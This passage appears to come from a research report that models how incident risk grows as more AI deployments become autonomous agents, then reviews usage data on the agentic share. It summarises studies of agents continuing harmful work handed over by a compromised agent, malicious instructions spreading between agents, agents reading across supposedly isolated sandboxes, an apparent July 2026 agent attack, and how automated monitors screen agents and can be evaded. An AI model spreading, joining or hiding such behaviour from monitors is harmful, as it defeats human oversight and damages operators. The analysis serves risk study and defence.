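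Records of human mistakes can help estimate the missing numbers. Trout and colleagues suggest using similar incidents without AI to estimate the cost of some AI incidents, because a company's legal exposure is much the same whether a chatbot or an employee copies protected text. Human records are a weaker guide to how AI mistakes happen. Trout and colleagues note that some agents have taken on a new persona after a catastrophic error, which human professionals do not typically do.

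### Later adopters

A hazard rate measured on the first 100,000 agents may not apply to the next 400,000, because early adopters are not a random sample. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of agent configurations on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that adoption in an occupation was more strongly associated with whether current AI tools could handle its tasks than with its wages or education levels. Early agents may therefore be doing the work that suits them best. As agents spread to less suitable work, the hazard rate could rise, unless the models improve quickly enough to handle that work well.

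Johnston and colleagues found that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. Users also gave Codex longer jobs, which leave more room for uncaught errors. By the researchers' automated estimate, 2.1% of individual users in December 2025 gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more, and 25.6% did in May 2026.

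Newcomers may also be less skilled. Anthropic's (2026) *Economic Index report* on learning curves found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was still 3 to 4 points after the report controlled for the task and other differences. People may learn from experience, or those who get poor results may stop using Claude. Either way, this is only weak evidence about hazard rates, because most unsuccessful conversations presumably do no harm.

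New agents could also be less hazardous than existing ones, because later adopters get newer models and can learn from other people's accidents, and some early adopters may have been unusually willing to take risks. The difference could make a forecast badly wrong. If the share rises from 10% to 50% of a million deployments and the 400,000 new agents are as hazardous as the first 100,000, the expected total is 55 incidents a year. The total is 135 if the new agents are three times as hazardous and 35 if they are half as hazardous.

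Old rates may be misleading even for the same users. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete is doubling about every four months. At that pace, a rate from a year ago describes agents whose longest tasks were about an eighth as long as today's. An analyst would do better to calculate a separate rate for the newest deployments, since future deployments will probably be more like these than like the average.

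## How total risk changes when systems fail together or affect one another

When many deployments fail independently, the number of incidents in a year usually stays close to the average. A bad year can be far worse when deployments share a fault, pass failures to one another, or compete for the attention of the same human reviewers. If failures spread or reviewers are overloaded, an agent's hazard rate depends on how many other agents there are, so total risk can jump as the agentic share rises instead of growing linearly.

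### One fault in many deployments

Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so many agents run on the same few models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that these agents will share weaknesses, and rival models may also share some because their training data overlap. A fault that hits many deployments at once is called a common shock. Stein's example is a popular model receiving a flawed update, which causes failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure.

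Nagaraj and Lee worked out what a common shock does to a large fleet of agents. In their model, the harm from agent k in a given period, here a year, is

Lₖ = aₖ·M·B + ξₖ.

B is 1 if the shock happens, which has probability p, and 0 otherwise. M is the harm that the shock does through an agent of average exposure, and aₖ is agent k's exposure relative to that average. The last term, ξₖ, is the harm the agent does for reasons of its own, independently of other agents, and its mean is μ. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent tends to

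M·p/(1 − τ) + μ.

Here τ sets the cut-off for expected shortfall, so τ = 95% means the worst 5% of years. The formula holds if p is at most 1 − τ.

In a large fleet, losses from the agents' separate accidents average out to about μ every year, but the loss M from the shock does not average out. If the shock's annual probability p is 1%, it occurs in a fifth of the worst 5% of years and adds 0.2M to the average loss in those years. It adds only 0.01M to the mean loss across all years, which is M·p + μ. Doubling the number of agents changes neither the 0.2M nor the 0.01M.

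Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 agents each lose an average of $50 a year through their own errors, and that a shock with a 1% chance of occurring each year would cost $10,000 per agent. The expected loss is $150 per agent, or $15 million in all. The expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of years, is $2,050 per agent, or $205 million. Without the shock, both totals would be close to $5 million. An insurer that watched this fleet for ten years without a shock would probably conclude that it was very safe.

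### When tools run on the same model

Nagaraj and Lee let exposure differ between agents, so their formula extends easily to a mixed population. Give each agentic deployment an exposure of 1 and each tool-like deployment an exposure of b. With an agentic share of s, the average exposure is s + (1 − s)b, and the expected shortfall becomes

M·[s + (1 − s)b]·p/(1 − τ) + μ.

The mean μ may also change with the share, in the way the straight-line formula describes. With p at 1% and τ at 95%, the shock adds the following amounts:

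| Agentic share | Tools escape the fault (b = 0) | Tools suffer half as much (b = 0.5) | Tools suffer nearly as much (b = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02M | 0.11M | 0.18M |
| 50% | 0.10M | 0.15M | 0.19M |
| 100% | 0.20M | 0.20M | 0.20M |

If the fault doesn't affect tools, raising the agentic share from 10% to 50% multiplies the shock's contribution by five. If it affects them 90% as much as it affects agents, the same increase adds only about 4%. The agentic share therefore matters less when the tools run on the same model as the agents.

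A shared model makes b high only if the fault also does harm when a person carries out the action. If an update makes a model careless about deleting files, coding agents will delete them, while a chatbot on the same model can at most recommend deleting them, so b is close to 0. If the model has learned that a dangerous combination of two medicines is safe, b is probably above 1, because patients mostly take such questions to chatbots rather than agents. In that case, replacing chatbots with agents that book meetings would reduce the damage from the shock. Nobody has estimated b for any real fault, and an average over all faults would not be very informative.

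### Agents that copy one another

Deployments can also act alike because they respond to each other. If trading agents sell when they see other agents selling, a small fall in prices can become a large one. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a similar pattern in an electricity grid, where trading agents follow one another and make prices volatile. The paper's examples are scenarios, and by its account research on such risks was only beginning.

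Nagaraj and Lee represent copying with a number λ between 0 and 1, the fraction of its peers' average harm that each agent adds to its own. Copying multiplies the fleet's average harm, including the part from a shock, by 1/(1 − λ). In a mixed population where agents copy the overall average and tools do not, the multiplier is 1/(1 − sλ), where s is the agents' share of the population. With λ at 0.5, the multiplier rises from 1.05 when agents are 10% of the population to 1.33 at 50% and 2 at 100%.

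If agents always copy one another to the same degree (a constant λ), copying only enlarges risks that already exist. But if they copy more in a crisis, they can fail together even when each runs on a different model. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, agents with no common fault had a λ of 0.1 in normal conditions and 0.6 in the 3% of periods that were stressful. The expected shortfall was about 70% above the mean.

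Nagaraj and Lee call the assumption that copying increases under stress a conjecture, and the evidence on copying in general is fairly reassuring. They cite an experiment in which Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a herding test previously used on finance professionals. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. But models told to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, so the operator's instructions can change λ.

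### The contagion threshold

A failure can also spread from one agent to another, for example when a hijacked agent writes a malicious instruction into a file that other agents read. Suppose each deployment has 20 links to others, chosen at random from the whole population, and a failure crosses each link with probability 0.1. Suppose also that only agents pass failures on, because a person reads a tool's output and stops anything suspicious. A failed agent affects 20 × 0.1 = 2 other deployments on average. A fraction s of those are agents, so the branching ratio, which is the average number of affected deployments that can spread the failure further, is 2s.

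Below a 50% share, the branching ratio is less than 1 and each round of failures is smaller on average than the one before. The average outbreak affects

1 + 2s + (2s)² + … = 1/(1 − 2s)

agents, which is only five at a 40% share. Above 50%, each round is larger on average than the last, and an outbreak can keep growing until it starts to run out of agents to reach. The contagion threshold in this example is therefore a 50% share.

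To find how far a large outbreak goes, let x be the fraction of agents it eventually reaches. An agent escapes only if the failure crosses none of its links to failed agents. On average it has 2s·x links that the failure would cross, and when such crossings are rare and independent, the chance of having none is exp(−2s·x). So

x = 1 − exp(−2s·x).

Above the threshold, this equation has one positive solution. You can find it by guessing a value for x, computing the right-hand side and repeating with the result. The solution is also the chance that an outbreak becomes large, since a random starting agent has to belong to the connected group that the failure can reach. The table applies this to a million deployments.

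| Agentic share | Branching ratio | Chance that an outbreak becomes large | Agents reached if it does | Average number of agents affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 | about 0 | none | 5 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 31% | 31% | 59,000 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 64% | 64% | 330,000 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 80% | 80% | 635,000 |

When the agentic share of deployments rises from 40% to 60%, the number of agents grows by half, but the average outbreak becomes about 12,000 times as large. A company could not have predicted this from any hazard rate it measured at 40%.

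The 50% threshold depends on the invented inputs. With 40 links per deployment it would be 25%, and with ten links even a population of only agents would not exceed it. A single broadcast channel can provide many links. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of trading systems built on language models, examines a forum where every agent reads every post. Even with the most resistant model in the study, the forum would exceed the threshold once it had more than ten agents. If ten times as many agents read each message, that cancels out a tenfold increase in a model's resistance.

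The assumption of random links is just as important. If agents linked only to other agents, the branching ratio would be 2 whatever their share of deployments, and a large outbreak among them would be possible even at a share of 5%. Hammond and colleagues think AI systems may come to interact more with each other than with people, because other AI systems are faster, cheaper and always available. The national share of agents would then be a poor guide to the risk, and a regulator would need to know which deployments are connected to each other.

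Tools can also pass on errors. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, and the researchers tested after each rewrite whether the article still supported correct answers to ten factual questions. The rate of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite was a tool-like task, and anyone who published a version for the next writer to use would have spread its errors. If tools passed on a fifth as many failures as agents, the branching ratio would be 2[s + 0.2(1 − s)], and the threshold would drop from 50% to 37.5%.

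### How readily agents adopt bad behaviour

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested whether an agent will continue harmful work that another agent has begun. They wrote 20 scenarios and had a model with weakened safeguards start a harmful job in each. The record of its work stopped just before the harmful action. They then gave this record to the agent being tested, presented as its own earlier work, with the single instruction "Continue".

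Across four models, the agents took the harmful action in 40–95% of these cases, but in only 0–5% of normal tasks. The rate was also 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the same harm. An agent that almost never misbehaves by itself may therefore be quite likely to join in.

These percentages are not transmission probabilities, because an agent has more reason to trust a half-finished job in its own history than a message from a stranger. The experiment also ended after one handover, so it does not show whether the second agent would have recruited a third. Wu and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a self-sustaining outbreak. Hammond and colleagues describe one in a simulation of up to a million agents, in which a single malicious image spread from agent to agent until it compromised the whole network.

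A security check that looks only for technical weaknesses can miss failures that spread by persuasion. Nagaraj and Lee consider a fleet in which stolen passwords and shared software give a branching ratio of 0.8, below the threshold of 1 for a large outbreak. If compromised agents can also persuade others to act, and this adds 0.4, the total is 1.2 and a large outbreak becomes possible. The two numbers add up only if a persuaded agent can then spread the failure by both routes. If it can spread the failure only by persuasion, the overall branching ratio is the larger number, 0.8, and the fleet stays below the threshold.

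### When reviewers run out of time

Human review can prevent many of these failures, but reviewers have a limited number of hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in high-loss fields, expresses the limit as

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewers' total time. Once V × L exceeds C, some outputs go unreviewed or every review becomes more superficial.

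Suppose a company has 10,000 jobs a week and gives a share s of them to agents, and each agent job involves four actions that need approval. Ten reviewers each spend 20 hours a week on approvals, at a minute and a half per action, so together they can review 8,000 actions a week. They can review every action until agents handle 20% of the jobs. Above that share, 40,000s − 8,000 actions a week go unreviewed. Suppose also that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that a proper review catches 90% of harmful actions.

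| Agentic share | Actions needing review | Unreviewed actions | Harmful actions that get through each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,000 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 8,000 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 16,000 | 8,000 | 8.8 |
| 80% | 32,000 | 24,000 | 24.8 |

Doubling the share from 10% to 20% doubles the number of harmful actions that get through, but doubling it again to 40% multiplies that number by 11. Past the limit, each extra action does ten times as much expected harm, because nobody is available to catch the 90% of harmful actions that would have been caught below it. These figures are also invented, but with any fixed capacity, harm rises faster once the capacity is exceeded.

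Reviewers who fall behind may hurry instead of leaving actions unreviewed. If the ten reviewers at the 40% share spent half as long on each action and caught only half of the harmful ones, eight a week would get through, only slightly fewer than the 8.8 that get through when some actions go unreviewed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that software that sends 500 actions a day to a person for review can give worse protection than software that sends five, because approving routine actions uses up the attention needed for the dangerous one.

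A company could increase its review capacity by hiring reviewers or retraining the clerks whose work the agents took over, though that would use up some of the money the agents were meant to save. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer, and slowing or pausing agents when the load exceeds it. They also suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse. If rules could safely clear four actions in five, the ten reviewers above could cope with a 100% share. But people do not fully agree on which actions are risky. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement was only 0.52, where 1 would be perfect.

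Some evidence from real deployments suggests that companies depend on human attention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. It also cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research of this kind uses artificial tasks or no data at all. The evidence that a limit exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence about the share of agentic deployments at which a typical company would reach it.

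A common shock can also overload reviewers who normally have time to spare. At a 15% share, the company's agents would produce 6,000 actions a week for review, and the reviewers could handle 8,000. If a faulty update doubled the number of actions, 4,000 a week would go unreviewed while the agents were least reliable.

### Defensive agents

Agents that monitor other agents, look for intruders or repair software add to the agentic share but may reduce total risk. In the model used by Wu and colleagues, the branching ratio depends partly on how long a failed agent stays active before it recovers or is isolated. If defensive agents halved that time, the branching ratio at an 80% share would fall from 1.6 to 0.8, and large outbreaks would no longer be possible. This would lower risk far more than the small increase in the agentic share from adding those agents would raise it.

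Defensive agents that run on one model can have a common blind spot, however. Nagaraj and Lee treat each monitor as a measuring instrument with some random error. If the errors of any two monitors have correlation r, averaging N monitors leaves a fraction

(1 − r)/N + r

of the error variance of a single monitor. With r at 0.3, ten monitors leave 37% of it and a hundred leave 31%. No number of copies can reduce it below 30%, so a few monitors on different models may be better than a hundred identical ones.

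Nagaraj and Lee also argue that an attacker who knows what the monitors can detect will switch to methods they can't, so more spending on detection could increase the worst losses. This requires a well-informed attacker with a good undetectable method, which many criminals are not likely to have. The argument also assumes that detection comes too late to stop an irreversible action. An approval step before a payment is early enough to stop it, and Nagaraj and Lee would count that step as prevention.

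They are more optimistic about using AI to find and remove dangerous permissions. In their model, the shock's contribution to irreversible harm is proportional to g(1 − c), where g is the fraction of agents exposed to the fault and c is the fraction of the extra danger that preventive controls remove. Letting only a tenth of the exposed agents keep a dangerous permission would therefore reduce that contribution as much as a control that was 90% effective across all of them.

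### Separating systems

Dividing agents into isolated groups limits how far a failure can spread. At a branching ratio of 2, a large outbreak reaches 80% of a connected fleet, but only 10% if the fleet is split into eight equal, isolated groups and the outbreak starts in one of them. An attacker who starts an outbreak in all eight groups removes this protection. The groups also have to actually be isolated. Wu and colleagues examined public software for testing agents and found that one popular program put supposedly separate agents on a shared network by default. In their test, one agent's environment could read files from another's until they switched off its network access. Isolation also prevents agents in different groups from cooperating, because they cannot communicate.

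Isolation doesn't protect against a fault in a model that every group uses. Companies need to use different models for that, and how much this helps depends on how extreme a loss one is worried about. Suppose agents are divided evenly between two models, each with an independent 1% chance of a shock. Shocks are then half as large but twice as likely as with one model, so their contribution to the average loss in the worst 5% of years remains 0.2M. Their contribution to the average loss in the worst 1% of years falls by almost half, from M to about 0.5M. With ten models, the contributions are about 0.11M for the worst 5% of years and 0.14M for the worst 1%.

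There is still a reasonable case for using one model if everyone's testing would make it safer. If that testing halved its chance of a shock to 0.5%, its contribution to the worst 5% of years would be 0.1M, slightly less than that of ten ordinary models. But its contribution to the worst 1% would be 0.5M, more than three times that of the ten models. A regulator who worries mainly about collapse should therefore prefer variety, even if the models are somewhat worse. This holds only if the models are independent, which is doubtful when their training data overlaps.

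### Learning from small failures

People fix things after accidents, so the transmission probability need not stay at 0.1. If the agentic share grew from 50% to 100% over two years, developers would have to halve that probability in the same period to hold the branching ratio at 1. They would learn which links to cut from small outbreaks below the threshold, so halving the probability seems quite achievable for failures that are frequent and visible.

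Common shocks offer fewer chances to learn. A shock with a 1% chance per year does not occur in most decades, and Nagaraj and Lee note that a supervisor may have seen one such event or none. Releasing updates gradually, as Hammond and colleagues recommend, can turn some large failures into small ones. If a developer gives an update to 5% of agents first and the fault appears within a week, the other 95% never receive it. A weakness that has no effect until an attacker discovers it would pass this test and reach every agent.

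### Which assumptions have evidence

Nagaraj and Lee's simulations confirm that their algebra is correct, but do not show how often shocks happen or how many links real agents have. The evidence is much stronger for some of the main assumptions than for others.

| Assumption | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Many agents depend on a few models | Strong, from the structure of the industry |
| Shocks have a particular probability and size | None beyond illustrative values |
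| Tools share part of the fault | Plausible for some faults, with no estimate of b |
| Agents adopt harmful behaviour from others | Laboratory tests with one handover |
| Failures spread through most of a real population | Simulations only |
| Reviewers have limited time and miss defects | Surveys and small experiments |
| Agents copy each other more under stress | None |

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the closest thing to a real outbreak, but it does not show whether the behavior spread between agents or arose in many of them separately. Most of the agents that used the message board joined the attack, as we would expect from contagion. But one model was mainly responsible, and the agents were taking the same kind of test, so many of them could have had the same idea independently. Wu and colleagues leave open how so many agents found the board.

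Nagaraj and Lee explain that total figures cannot distinguish a common shock from contagion or copying, because all three make agents fail together. Researchers could make this distinction by giving identical agents the same task in a sealed environment and letting only half of them communicate. If both halves misbehaved equally often, the shared model or the task would be the likely cause, and cutting the links between agents would not help.

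## What usage data show about the current share

Every calculation in the last two sections assumes an agentic share, but nobody has measured that share for AI use as a whole. Companies and researchers count what they can observe, such as downloads, tool calls or tokens. Agents account for most of the tokens on at least one large platform, but people probably still send most of their requests to chatbots.

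### What developers install

Many developers connect agents to outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that gives an agent one or more functions, and developers often publish their servers for anyone to install. Stein collected 19,388 of these servers, with 177,436 functions in total, and had a language model label each function as a perception, reasoning or action tool. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning checked samples of the labels and agreed with 81%.

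Action tools made up 36% of the published functions. Their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and among servers from registered companies, that share rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the increase came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Total downloads also grew, from about 80,000 a month in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so downloads of action tools grew far more than their share did.

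This is good evidence that developers increasingly equip agents to act. It doesn't measure what share of deployments are agentic, because the collection includes only tools meant for agents and leaves out chatbots without tools.

A download also shows only that somebody installed a server, not that an agent used it. Stein had download data for just 3,854 of the servers and had to count each installation as one use of every function on the server. An email server with six functions that change something and four that only read would therefore count as 60% action, even if agents only used it to read. The data leave out companies' private tools and the ready-made connections that people switch on in a chatbot. Stein thinks the downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, rather than what they run every day.

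### What agents do when they run

Anthropic came closer to measuring actions by randomly sampling 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Claude then assessed each call in context. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

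The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. The researchers checked Claude's labels by hand and found that it was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The figure could also miss some involvement, because a customer may review an agent's work later in software that Anthropic cannot see.

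Sampling individual calls gives long jobs more weight than short ones. Suppose people are involved in nine short jobs of five calls each, but not in one long job of 105 calls. They are then involved in 90% of the jobs but only 30% of the calls. Anthropic's data may reflect a similar effect. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If complex tasks also need more calls, as seems likely, people are involved in a larger share of jobs than of calls.

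The 0.8% figure is less reassuring when counted by job. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 50 calls would have a 33% chance of including at least one irreversible call. The real chance is probably lower, because irreversible actions tend to come from the same agents. For example, an agent that emails customers may send emails all day, while one that edits test files sends none.

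Anthropic suggests two reasons why human involvement falls as tasks become more complex. Approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Either way, the tasks that are hardest to check seem to get less supervision.

Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Programmers can test code before they release it and can usually restore an earlier version, so the 0.8% figure would be a poor guide to agents in medicine or finance. It also covers one provider's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, before much of the recent growth in agent use.

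### The deployment overhang

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, so it measured how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The increase was smooth, whereas better models alone would probably have produced a jump at each release. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concluded that there was a significant deployment overhang, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than their users grant them.

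An overhang matters for forecasting because the agentic share could rise without any new model. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code experience let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Under the strict rule described earlier, that change alone would raise the agentic share. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the agent and step in rather than approve its actions in advance, which works well when a mistake unfolds slowly but not when the agent deletes a database before anyone can react.

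The size of the overhang is uncertain. Anthropic compared these longest stretches, which had since fallen to about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. As Anthropic acknowledges, METR's figure is the time a person would need, not the time the model runs, so the two are not directly comparable. Some of the apparent overhang could also be justified caution, since a user might sensibly refuse to leave a job unattended when it has a 50% chance of failure.

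The gap may have narrowed or widened since, because users have given agents longer jobs but the models have improved too.

### Shares of tokens

Token counts give some of the highest published shares for agents, and several of these counts come from companies that profit from token use. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to hundreds of models. The researchers all worked for OpenRouter or for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in it. They saw only metadata, such as the length of each request and whether the model had called a tool.

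Aubakirova and colleagues found that requests ending in a tool call accounted for about 15% of tokens by late 2025, according to Stein's summary. They nevertheless concluded that the median request was already part of an agent-like loop. They based this partly on longer prompts and the growing use of models that reason before answering, but people also paste long documents into chatbots and ask them hard questions. The tool-call figure does not support a claim about the median request.

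OpenRouter has since published much larger numbers. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports seven-day averages for August 2026 of 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for humans. Agents therefore used 84% of the total, excluding a third category of "mixed" traffic. Since February, when agents overtook humans, agents' use had grown 14-fold and humans' 2.8-fold.

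We can't read the change from 15% to 84% as growth alone, because OpenRouter changed how it classifies usage. It now labels each customer's access key as agentic, human or mixed, using seven signals that include the rate of tool calls and the gaps between requests. Every token from an agentic key counts as agentic, whether or not the request it came from involved a tool call.

More than 85% of the agents' tokens were also cached, meaning the models had already processed that text. Excluding those tokens, agents used less than 1.1 trillion, compared with 1.4 trillion for humans. Some of the human tokens were presumably cached too, so agents' share of new text would be somewhere between the share these figures imply and 84%.

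Counting only output tokens avoids the problem of rereading. TechRadar's *'The EU's next chapter in AI is agentic'* reports OpenAI's finding that agents produced 55% of the output tokens among its business customers in the European Union. National figures ranged from 22% in Slovenia to 85% in Lithuania. The work done in these economies differs far less than that, so a few heavy customers may largely determine a small country's figure.

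### Agents that stop for the weekend

If agents worked independently of people, they would presumably keep working on Sundays. Economists at Ramp, which provides corporate payment cards, tested this with customer data. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly AI tokens fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions was 6.5%.

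An agent that ran evenly all week would use a seventh of its tokens, about 14%, on Sunday. If such agents used a tenth of all tokens and the rest followed the weekly pattern of card spending, Sunday's share would be about 7.3%. Ramp's figure therefore suggests that always-on agents account for well under a tenth of its customers' tokens. The economists concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

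The evidence about who starts AI tasks is stronger than the evidence about who supervises them. An employee can launch an agent on a weekday morning, go to a meeting and check the result after lunch. OpenRouter would count the agent's tokens as agentic and Ramp would count them as ordinary weekday use, so both companies' figures could be right. Some autonomous agents, such as those that process invoices from other businesses, also have less work at weekends. Ramp's data are also skewed towards start-ups. Its lead economist says almost all the AI spending comes from fast-growing technology companies with venture funding.

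### Conversations and consumers

Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, is useful mainly for showing how much the product itself affects delegation. The newest edition, *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, a figure that includes Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

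Claude's autonomy was rated from 1 to 5 in each conversation. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, and about two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. When both groups used the same model, Sonnet, a gap of 0.26 points remained. People who like to delegate may be drawn to Claude Code, but the result fits the idea that autonomy depends on the deployment as well as the model.

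The Index also divides conversations into automation, where the user gives Claude a task and adds little further input, and augmentation, where the two work on it together. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic found that augmentation had grown to just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat site, while automation dominated business use through the API. Augmentation rose slightly again in February, and coding was moving from the site to the API, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

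Conversations on the chat site can look more collaborative even as total delegation increases, because programmers may move their most automated work to Claude Code. A more collaborative mix on the chat site therefore doesn't show that people were turning away from agents. Automation in this sense is also a poor proxy for the agentic share. Asking Claude to translate a document counts as automation, but the deployment is tool-like if a person decides what to do with the translation.

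The main study of consumer agents, by Yang and colleagues, covers Comet, a browser from the search company Perplexity whose agent can do things like book flights. Productivity and learning tasks dominated its use between July and October 2025. In Stein's comparison, computing and mathematical work made up 30% of Comet queries but 92% of downloads of public agent tools. Consumer agents therefore seem to do more varied work than developers' downloads suggest. But everyone in the Comet study was using an agent, so the study cannot measure what share of consumers use one.

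Chat assistants are still used far more than agents. Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* describes an estimate that people opened six leading assistants 76 billion times in September 2026, 37% more than a year earlier. The estimate covers websites and mobile apps but not desktop apps, so it leaves out some agent use. It also does not distinguish a question to ChatGPT from a task given to an agent inside ChatGPT.

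SpaceX's Grok Bot, one of the most autonomous consumer products, provides "AI teammates" that each have a cloud computer. It had about 600,000 daily users in late October 2026, according to Freedom Bunker, while OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Shopping agents have done less well. OpenAI introduced a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT in September 2025 and scaled it back in March 2026, after it reportedly failed to drive sales.

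### Companies and programmers

In a 2026 McKinsey survey cited by Tom's Hardware, 40% of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Such surveys show how widely agents have spread, but a company with one helpdesk agent can give the same answer as one with ten thousand. Use is very concentrated. Ramp estimates that the top 1% of its AI-buying customers account for roughly 80% of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic.

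Agent use is heavier among programmers. In a report on Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic states that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. A survey that only counted AI users would give each of these programmers the same weight as someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week.

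### Inside the AI laboratories

AI companies use agents more heavily than almost anyone else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also released its own numbers.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is level 4, at which AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close human direction. More than 90% of the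 work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

The agentic share of this work could therefore be 26% or more than 90%, depending on whether deployments under close human direction count as agentic. Under the definition used here, 26% is the better figure, but it is rough because Anthropic derived it from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

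METR also examined AI's role at the company. By Globaia's summary, it concluded that AI had sped up research mainly by helping researchers, and could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. Claude could still lead a quarter of the work, if that quarter is the less important part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this in much detail.

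Agents' share is far higher when measured in hours. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, or 86% of the total. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's, and one employee can run several agents at once, but the ratio helps explain why human attention has become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

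Anthropic relies on software for most of this checking. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its main internal platform in August, and an automatic monitor screened every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 of the month's billion decisions. A second system reviewed agents' transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week, and about 50 of those went to a person.

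Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. The monitoring system therefore sends about one in every one or two million transcripts to a person. Employees also supervise their own agents, so actual human oversight is higher, but this arrangement is not step-by-step direction.

### Why the figures differ so much

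The table lists the main results. Only some of them measure an agentic share, and no two have the same denominator and population.

| What the figure counts | Where and when | Result | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published tools | Public MCP servers, to February 2026 | 36% can act | Stein | Leaves out private tools |
| Tool downloads | Public MCP servers, February 2026 | 65% can act | Stein | Installing a tool is not using it |
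| Tool calls | Claude API, late 2025 to early 2026 | 73% involve a person; 0.8% are irreversible | Anthropic | Long jobs count more |
| All tokens | OpenRouter, August 2026 | 84% agentic, without mixed traffic | Tom's Hardware | Mostly rereading |
| Output tokens | OpenAI's EU business customers, 2026 | 55% agentic | TechRadar | Heavy users dominate |
| Conversations | Claude.ai, November 2025 | Just under half automated | Anthropic | Automated does not mean agentic |
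| Organisations | Large organisations, 2026 | 40% scaling agents | Tom's Hardware | Ignores the amount of use |
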